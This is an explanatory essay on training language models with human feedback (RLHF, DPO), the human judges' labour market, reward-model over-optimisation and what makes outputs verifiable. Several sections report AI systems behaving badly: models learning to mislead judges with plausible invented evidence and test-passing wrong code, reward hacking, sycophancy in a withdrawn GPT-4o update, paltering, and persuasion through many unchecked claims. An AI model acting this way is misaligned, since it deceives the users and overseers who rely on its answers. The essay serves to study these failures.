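The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The number $\beta$ scales the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to write a certain answer, the penalty on that answer is $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$.

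Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. On very different outputs, a high score may reflect an error in the reward model.

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy gives an output its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by a number $Z(x)$ that makes all the probabilities add up to 1:

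$$P^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Suppose A and B, with their scores of 1.2 and 0.2, are the only possible answers, and the starting model writes A 20 per cent of the time. How often the trained model writes A then depends heavily on $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Probability of A after training |
|---|---|
| 10 | 22% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

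The solution changes the proportions of outputs that the starting model could already write. An output that starts a million times less probable than its rival needs a score 13.8$\beta$ higher to become equally probable. In practice, it may remain less probable even with that score, because reinforcement learning can score only the outputs that the policy samples. The starting model's knowledge therefore limits what human judgement can add within a realistic amount of training.

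### Direct preference optimisation

Developers can't compute this solution directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around the problem by turning the formula round. If a policy is the best response to some reward, then its probabilities reveal that reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{P^*(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

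The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$, which is the same for both outputs, cancels. The probability that a judge prefers A then depends only on how much more or less likely each output has become since the start. The policy can therefore learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

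Before training, the policy equals the starting model, so both logarithms are 0, the predicted preference is 50 per cent and the loss is 0.69. If the judge preferred A, and training makes A twice as likely and B half as likely, then with $\beta$ = 0.5 the implied difference in reward is 0.5 × ln 4, or 0.69. The predicted preference for A rises to 67 per cent and the loss falls to 0.41. Updates give more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

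In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising and answering single requests. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says it makes training much simpler and more stable. But DPO still needs the comparisons and makes the same assumption about how judges choose. In its basic form, it also learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas a separate reward model can score new outputs as the policy changes.

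### Who the judges are now

By 2026 the companies that recruit judges had tens of thousands of them, many of them doctors, lawyers and engineers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) explains that AI companies turned to professionals because chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were often too unreliable for real work. Software was an exception, because a program can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work in their fields looks like.

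One of these workers, who goes by the pseudonym Katya, joined a project run by Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people were writing prompts, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours, and nobody had told Katya whose model the work was for. Two days after she started, the work stopped, and a supervisor later announced that the project was over.

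Doctors do similar work. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold describes Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks a model questions from real cases and looks for answers that are misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Mercor's experts grade answers against a rubric they write in consultation with others in their field. Developers can then turn the grades into rewards.

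The size of this business is uncertain. An analyst at PitchBook, which tracks private companies, told Gold that the market was worth at least $17 billion. Reports of Mercor's revenue in early 2026 differ widely. In February, its chief executive gave Gold an annual rate of over $500 million. For about the same time, bianet reports $760 million and Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports $1 billion. bianet and Dagens PS agree on about $2 billion by June, but this is gross revenue, which includes money that Mercor passes on to its contractors. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, report nearly $1 billion, also gross, for its competitor Handshake. Scale AI told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that over half of its training work now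 involved reinforcement learning, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale AI sells these services, and outsiders cannot easily check the claim.

Advertised pay varies widely. The top rate in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, is $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer. According to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), Scale AI's platform Outlier offers doctors in the United States up to $180 an hour, and people who work in Tagalog in the Philippines up to $7.50. Rates differ even within a profession. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found that on 4 December 2026 the best-paying platform advertised $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance, and the worst-paying $24. Advertised rates also give little information about what people earn over a month. Dagens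 PS reports that Mercor gives its own average as $111 an hour and the average for AI trainers generally as $31.

Some of this work has little of the patient supervision that Stiennon and colleagues described. A communications specialist told bianet that her client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, withheld pay for tasks that ran over, and tripled the number of workers. Her paid hours fell from 20 a week to three in her last two weeks, and she spent unpaid time refreshing the screen to check for new tasks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about the changing guidelines, and some posted "No DMs!" on their profiles.

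Several of these disputes have reached the courts. Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses, but denied breaking the law. Infobae reports that the judge had not given final approval by 17 November. In Texas, a lawsuit accuses Mercor of wrongly treating lawyers, doctors and engineers as independent contractors. Less specialised data work also continues, often on poor terms. In a survey of American data workers by the union CWA, only 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer. In January 2026, workers in Dublin went on strike over pay, leave and union recognition, according to the research organisation SOMO. Their employer provides AI training and other services to Meta.

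Rushed judges with unclear guidelines probably make more mistakes, but outsiders can't measure how many. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model had come with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders also don't know how much of the preference data for the latest models comes from people and how much from other models.

### What the method assumes

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that every output has one underlying score and that judgements vary randomly around it. But some disagreements come from differences in taste, which a single score can only average. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to make a model funnier, and its chief executive told Gold that this was difficult because humour varies so much from place to place.

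Random errors in human judgements do less harm than one might expect, because the trained policy can be far more consistent than its judges. Suppose judges pick the better of two outputs 60 per cent of the time and their errors are random. With enough comparisons, the learned difference in reward approaches ln(60/40), or about 0.41, in favour of the better output. If the two outputs start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, the exact solution gives the better one a probability of 98 per cent.

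The same arithmetic applies when judges prefer the worse output 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because it sounds more confident. The policy then produces the worse output 98 per cent of the time, and collecting more comparisons only makes the reward model's estimate of the mistaken preference more precise. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, warns that ignoring systematic bias could lead to poor inferences about what people want. The method therefore needs judges who can tell which output is better, at least on average, and whose errors don't favour anything the policy can learn to produce.

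Agreement between judges doesn't establish either condition. InstructGPT's labellers agreed on 72.6 per cent of comparisons. They would have agreed about that often if each had independently picked the better output 84 per cent of the time, but people with a shared mistaken preference could agree just as often. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labellers to skip outputs they lacked the expertise to judge. This avoids some bad comparisons, but the reward model then has to extrapolate from subjects the labellers understood.

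Even an expert may not know which of two proposed drug molecules binds more strongly. If chemists do no better than a coin toss, the difference in reward is zero and training does not change the policy's relative odds of proposing each molecule. If they pick the stronger binder 55 per cent of the time and their errors are random, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 a policy that starts at even odds would propose the stronger binder 88 per cent of the time. But if they favour molecules that resemble known drugs, whether or not those molecules bind, the policy will learn to do the same.

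## When human approval and correctness come apart

The argument's second premise is that judges reward what they can recognise. They also reward things they mistake for quality, such as length or a confident tone. The harm depends less on the number of mistakes than on whether they follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose a judge gives a 1 to each answer they accept and a 0 to each they reject, but makes random errors, rejecting 10 per cent of right answers and accepting 20 per cent of wrong ones. Right answers then average 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2. Right answers still score higher, but the gap is 0.7 instead of the 1 that an error-free judge would produce.

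Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this case for rewards of 0 or 1. The gap in average reward is

$$J = (1 - \text{false negative rate}) - \text{false positive rate},$$

where the false negative rate is the share of right answers that the judge rejects. In their idealised model, the share of right answers grows whenever $J$ is above zero, drifts without direction at zero and shrinks below it. Random errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. When they trained a small model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards, learning also turned into unlearning at about $J = 0$.

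Other experiments are mostly consistent with this. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model on programming tasks with various random error rates. In the four settings closest to the example above, the best average reward on uncorrupted tests was between 0.89 and 0.91, no worse than with error rates of 5 per cent. It dropped to 0.78 when the checker's verdicts were random. These figures are peaks from single runs, so small differences mean little. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reports that one model reached 72 per cent on a mathematics test after researchers flipped the rewards on 40 per cent of its training questions, against 76 per cent without any flips. But the simple theory is incomplete, because a Llama model collapsed at 30 per cent, where $J$ was still 0.4.

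A systematic error depends on some property of the answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled test in which Egashira and colleagues built a flaw into a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any wrong answer that contained the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent for a sound checker. When the trigger was "Certainly" at the start of an answer, accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. A flaw that worked only half the time did no such harm, because the trigger earned too little extra reward. The damage grew with how much extra reward the trigger earned and how often the model already used it.

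Judges' preference for confident prose can have the same effect. Suppose a right answer scores 1.0 and a persuasive wrong one scores 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, judges prefer the wrong answer 62 per cent of the time. The exact solution to the previous section's penalised objective multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by $e^{0.5/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Wrong answer after training, if it starts at 50% | Wrong answer after training, if it starts at 1% |
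|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 60% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

If the starting model is equally likely to write the right answer or the persuasive one, and $\beta$ is 0.1, training raises the average score from 1.25 to 1.50 while the share of right answers falls from 50 per cent to under 1 per cent. A developer who watched only the score would see steady progress. A strong penalty (a large $\beta$) limits the fall in right answers, especially when the starting model rarely writes the persuasive answer, but it limits useful learning just as much.

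### Over-optimisation

A language model can write a vast number of answers, and a reward model will overrate some of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of training a language model increasingly hard to raise a reward model's score.

Measuring true quality at every stage would have required a great many human judgements, so the researchers used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used 90 per cent of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

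They did this with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

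The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ sets how soon it starts to fall. With made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the first curve peaks at a gold score of 1 when $d = 2$, which is the distance reached by picking the best of about 150 answers. At $d = 4$ the gold score is back to 0, the average score of the starting policy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with $n$ up to 60,000.

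Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion. The KL penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. It worked like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

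The fall in the gold score is more surprising than the shortfall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise, both normally distributed, with an average noise of zero. If $\mu$ is the average gold score, then among outputs with proxy score $s$ the expected gold score is

$$\mu + \frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}\,(s - \mu).$$

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of gold score, so the gold score never goes down. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to systematic failure on unfamiliar outputs. For example, the reward model may learn to score length highly if longer answers are always better in its training data. The policy then writes answers much longer than any in that data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps.

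Later researchers found the same rise and fall in other set-ups. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) saw it even with DPO, which has no separate reward model, and with two related methods. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the results with human summaries. With weak penalties, most runs did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, and the smallest model over-optimised most. The problem remained after correcting for length. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the pattern remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. However, the exact laws are still incomplete. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*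 (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no formula for its effect.

Many proposed remedies improve the reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists methods that take the reward model's uncertainty into account, retrain it or merge several models. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeatedly adjusts the reward model to suit the current policy's outputs. This method reached a higher final reward than standard PPO without collecting new data. Developers can also ask people for new comparisons as the policy changes.

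These remedies make the reward model match its judges more closely, which does not help if the judges are wrong. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study, which treated its gold model as correct by definition. They cite a robotic hand, from work by Christiano and colleagues, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The people watching approved, so a reward model that matched their judgement perfectly would have rewarded the behaviour too.

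### An experiment with human judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the judges' errors. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

The first task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments for this task. The other had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two models.

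The second task came from APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. The model was DeepSeek-Coder, also with 7 billion parameters. There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated the judges in a pilot study, who had written two or three simple tests. A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward correlated more strongly with human verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

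The judges were 35 native English speakers recruited through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students experienced in Python. They had three minutes for each question about a passage and ten minutes for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They could consult the passage or run the program on their own tests. Nobody saw the same question twice or knew which model had produced an answer. Each task had 250 questions, for which the judges assessed outputs from before and after reinforcement learning.

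| Setting | Change in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed cannot explain the rise. The judges did not try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes on the passages before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

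The trained models' wrong answers had fewer obvious faults. On the passages, the earlier models sometimes argued for one answer and then the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. The trained models argued consistently and invented evidence that was more plausible, including statistics. Their wrong programs were harder to read and less likely to contain the mistakes judges usually look for first. One program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the tests in APPS.

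As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness. They rewarded a QuALITY answer only if it was right, and a program only if it passed every test. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. How misleading the models became therefore depended on what the reward measured, not just on the use of reinforcement learning.

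### How far the result extends

The models were small, and the judges had only three minutes. An average passage would take perhaps a quarter of an hour to read, so they could only search for the relevant part. More time would probably have helped on these tasks, since people with no time limit produced the answer key. But hurried judging is not unusual. Wen and colleagues note that public comparison sites often collect verdicts from anonymous users who spend about a minute on each.

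A more serious objection concerns the training itself. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and re-ran the question-answering experiment with the general reward. The software had cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 per cent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. The policy could hardly learn to answer correctly under these conditions.

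Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern: the reward rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they kept the new model but left out part of the passage again, it learned little beyond guessing. It didn't show the original pattern either, so the missing text cannot fully explain that pattern.

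This replication covers only one of the three settings, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They found milder flaws in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real judges can't check long documents either. But their paper doesn't mention this choice and presents the set-up as standard practice.

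The judges' measured errors are still a valid finding about those particular models. The experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models when the necessary information is available. It is more useful as an example of training without that information, which a chemist looking at an untested molecule also lacks.

### Confidence, flattery and persuasion

Other studies have identified features that win approval without making an answer better. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive and how complex the outputs were. People preferred more assertive outputs, and assertiveness also made them worse at spotting errors. Factual accuracy had too little influence on overall preference scores. The study offers only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive.

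*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of the model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a large increase. In a product-recommendation test, it also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Wen and colleagues point out that the paper's human experiments are limited because the prompt told the model to deceive people.

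Sycophancy has also caused trouble in a product used by millions. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model had done well in the company's automated tests, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said it felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

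Those ratings came from users, who may like an answer because it agrees with them. Paid judges at least have instructions and no personal stake in the question. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led real products to mislead people, but they doubt that Wen and colleagues' results show how often training on paid judges' feedback has the same effect.

The models in these experiments are also much weaker than current ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer models can change people's minds, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader, then rated it again. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who had helped choose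 the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

A coaching tool that let the debaters practise against the AI did not significantly improve their results. The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as a person. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without this restriction and 12 with it. Across all the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

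In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. Five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers could re-contact.

Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to persuade and did not train them on the listeners' reactions, so the study doesn't show that RLHF causes this behaviour. Changing someone's opinion on a policy is also different from getting a wrong answer past a judge who is paid to find errors. But the study weakens the hope that larger models would solve the problem. Current models can produce convincing claims faster than people can check them, and a reward for approval would favour outputs that use this ability. The restricted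 condition suggests that shorter answers and more time could help judges, though both would slow the collection of training data.

### When the judge cannot check at all

If people who cannot tell which of two outputs is better chose at random, training would favour neither, but they often choose by a feature they can see. Suppose chemists who cannot predict binding score molecules that resemble known drugs 0.5 higher than unfamiliar ones, and the policy at first proposes equal numbers of each. With $\beta$ at 0.1, 99 per cent of its proposals will resemble known drugs after training. The share that bind will rise only if molecules that resemble known drugs bind more often than unfamiliar ones, and the chemists don't know whether they do.

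| Familiar-looking molecules that bind | Unfamiliar molecules that bind | Proposals that bind, before training | Proposals that bind, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 8% | 12% | 10% | 8% |

The chemists' approval rises by the same amount in every row. In the top row, their judgements give useful information about which molecules bind, even though none of the chemists can recognise one that does. But the gain stops at 12 per cent, because their scores for familiar-looking molecules don't depend on whether those molecules bind.

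The second premise therefore needs correcting. Training on human judgement reinforces whatever judges respond to, which may correlate with quality positively, negatively or not at all.

Agreement between people and an AI judge doesn't show which row applies. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that this agreement is meaningless when people give an answer without holding a real view. Wen and colleagues could see that approval differed from correctness because they had an answer key and a full set of tests. To check the molecules, somebody would have to make a sample of the proposed ones and measure how many bind.

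## What makes an output easy or hard to verify

Verifying an output means finding out whether it is good without taking its author's word for it. How hard this is depends on who or what can check the output, and most outputs fit at least one of five cases.

- A program can check the output. It can compare the answer to a contest problem with a key, or run a software fix against a test suite.
- A competent reader can check it. A doctor can see that advice to a patient overlooks a warning sign, and a mathematician can work through a proof, though that may take weeks.
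- Only an experiment can tell. Nobody can see whether a new molecule binds its protein, but a laboratory can measure it.
- Only long-run consequences can tell. The effects of a pension reform appear over decades, mixed with the effects of everything else that happened meanwhile.
- People share no standard. Two careful readers may disagree about a poem when neither has overlooked anything.

Some outputs fit more than one case. A doctor can judge part of the advice given to a patient by reading it, but whether it helped depends on what happens later. An assay can show that a molecule binds, but patients may still discover a side effect ten years later.

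Researchers often use "non-verifiable" for everything outside the first case. *RLVE* (2025) applies it to creative writing and to deep research, in which a model compiles a report from many sources. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025) groups writing, medical consultation and policy making as "creative domains" where ground truth is often missing. Zhou, Liu and colleagues list chemistry, biology, law and business as fields that rule-based checking cannot cover. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tests its training method on short stories and health questions, and calls judgements of quality in both subjective.

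Outputs that no program can check are hard to verify for different reasons. Whether a molecule binds its target is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and more laboratory time would help establish it, but there may be no such fact about whether a poem is good. The LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares the usual two-way split between easy and hard to verify tasks to "splitting birds into ravens and non-ravens". One commenter on the post expects AI to take over tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than the other kinds.

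Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, makes a similar point about the claim that reasoning models do best on questions with a definite answer. Whether a certain reaction will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it takes an experiment. A poem that must satisfy a list of constraints has no single right answer, but a reader can quickly check whether it meets them.

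### Solving and checking

A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. In his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei generalizes from such differences to propose a "verifier's law", under which the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

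Motwani and colleagues define the same asymmetry for a single model. Let $\bar{G}$ be the average quality of one output, and $\bar{V}^{(N)}$ the average quality of the output the model picks as the best of $N$ attempts. The model has a generation–verification gap if, for some $N$,

$$\bar{V}^{(N)} - \bar{G} > 0.$$

Suppose the quality of a model's stories is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5. A perfect judge who picks the best of four stories would get 0.8 on average, a gap of 0.3, while a judge who picks at random would get 0.5, a gap of zero. Measuring the gap requires an independent score of quality. For stories, Motwani and colleagues used the verdicts of a stronger model, GPT-5.2, while molecules would require an assay.

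Wei lists five properties that make a solution easy to verify: people agree on what a good solution is (objective truth), checking one solution takes seconds (speed), many checks can run at once (scale), the verdict correlates closely with quality (low noise), and solutions to the same problem are easy to rank (graded reward). The four running examples differ widely on these properties.

| Property | Contest problem | Software fix | Advice to a patient | Drug molecule |
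|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Mostly, though programmers disagree about good code | Partly, since doctors disagree about some cases | Yes for binding, less so for whether benefits justify side effects |
| Speed | Under a second | Seconds to minutes | Minutes for a doctor's opinion, up to years for the outcome | Hours or days for an assay, years for a trial |
| Scale | Very large | Large | As many as doctors have time for | Hundreds in a simple assay, very few in trials |
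| Low noise | Yes, though bad reasoning can reach the right number | Depends on what the tests cover | No, since patients also get better or worse for other reasons | Fair for an assay, which measures only one property |
| Graded reward | No, only right or wrong | Share of tests passed | Rubric score | Yes, binding strength is a number |

The contest problem lacks a graded reward, but Wei notes that averaging right-or-wrong results over many problems produces one. The drug molecule has an objective answer and a natural scale, at least for binding, but molecules are slow to check and hard to check in large numbers. This difficulty differs from the poem's.

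In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that ordinary software automates what people can specify, while AI automates what they can verify. He proposed a shorter list than Wei's, in which a model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each. The first condition adds to Wei's list. A program can restore the broken software so that the model can try another fix, but a doctor cannot return a patient to the day before treatment to try different advice.

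### Four awkward cases

Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, so Wei uses it as an example with almost no asymmetry. Yet a computer can do the sum in well under a second, and developers could easily train a model on millions of such sums. Training requires a check that takes little computation, and a check can meet that requirement because the whole task takes little computation.

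Wei gives the example of a diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", that takes a few seconds to propose and years to assess. Researchers could get a quicker result by weighing people after a month, but weight is a proxy for long-run health, and a model trained to recommend diets that lower weight might recommend some that do harm later.

An essay may take longer to fact-check than to write. A competent reader can check each claim, so the essay is verifiable in principle, but the time required rises with the number of claims. The AI systems that out-persuaded elite debaters made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. At five minutes per claim, checking one conversation would take about three hours. A judge with less time has to accept most of the claims unchecked or reject them all.

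An answer key can make a hard problem easy to verify. A contest problem may take a strong student hours, but once somebody has worked out the answer, a program can check any number of attempts against it. Wei calls this front-loading the work. Ease of verification therefore depends on what the checker has as well as on the task. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, separates problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with tests, from those that need privileged information, such as an answer key.

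An answer key holds only answers that somebody has already found. A model can practise on solved problems and then apply the skill to unsolved ones, but the key can't confirm the new answers. A laboratory could build a key by measuring 1,000 molecules, but the key would cover only those molecules.

Some outputs can be checked without an answer key. Wei's example comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions and tests them. It looked for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. A program can confirm that the pieces fit and compute the size of the outer hexagon, so it can identify an arrangement that beats every known one, even if no person could have spotted it by eye. The argument against human signals doesn't apply here, because a computer judges each output using a scoring rule that people supply.

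### How many verdicts a day

If a check takes one second, 1,000 machines can run 86.4 million checks a day. Laboratories often run assays on plates with 384 wells, each holding one test. One plate a day gives 384 measurements, 1/225,000 as many. A 52-week clinical trial gives one result a year on whether a drug works.

The Thinking Machines experiment on mathematics problems needed 320,000 verdicts, which makes a convenient unit of comparison.

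| Check | Verdicts | Time for 320,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One-second program on 1,000 machines | 86.4 million a day | About 5 minutes |
| One 384-well plate a day | 384 a day | 2.3 years |
| One doctor, five minutes per answer, eight hours a day | 96 a day | 9 years |
| One 52-week trial at a time | 1 a year | 320,000 years |

These figures somewhat understate how much information a laboratory can provide. A measurement that can distinguish ten levels of binding gives up to 3.3 bits, compared with one bit for a right-or-wrong result. More funding would also allow more plates. A thousand laboratories running one plate each would produce 384,000 measurements a day, enough for the whole mathematics experiment.

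Speed and scale are separate properties, because extra laboratories allow more tests at once but don't shorten the wait for each result. If a plate takes a day to give a result, a policy that learns from fresh results can complete at most 365 rounds of proposing, measuring and updating in a year. If a trial takes a year, the policy can complete only one round, even if a thousand trials run in parallel.

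Useful training doesn't always need that many verdicts. OpenAI's labellers ranked outputs for only 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT's reward model, and a lab running one plate a day would make that many measurements in 86 days. Developers could also train a model to predict assay results and use its predictions as the reward, though this risks over-optimisation.

### How well the claim holds up

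Wei's claim that ease of training is proportional to verifiability makes more sense as a ranking, in which a task that is easier to check is easier to train for, other things being equal. Wei gives no unit for either quantity and no rule for combining the five properties, so nobody could check whether doubling one doubles the other.

The ranking has exceptions. The arithmetic checker that accepted any wrong answer containing the word "python" was as fast and scalable as a sound one, but training on it ruined the model. A perfect checker also doesn't help if every attempt fails.

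People also have to decide what a program should check. Keles argues that verification isn't sufficient as a general principle. He asks whether two people would write identical tests for the same system. Code that passes one person's tests may not satisfy another person who has to maintain it.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also says that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. Researchers therefore chose the benchmarks partly because they were easy to check. Showing that verifiability made the difference would require a fair number of hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, and the benchmarks include very few.

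Models may be strong at some verifiable tasks partly because labs give those tasks more attention and money. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy said that models are strong where a task is verifiable and "labs care". Companies build many training environments for code because code is valuable, and probably leave out other tasks that a program could check just as well. His other example is chess, where he attributes much of the improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to games that OpenAI added to the pretraining data, which the model learned to imitate without a verifier.

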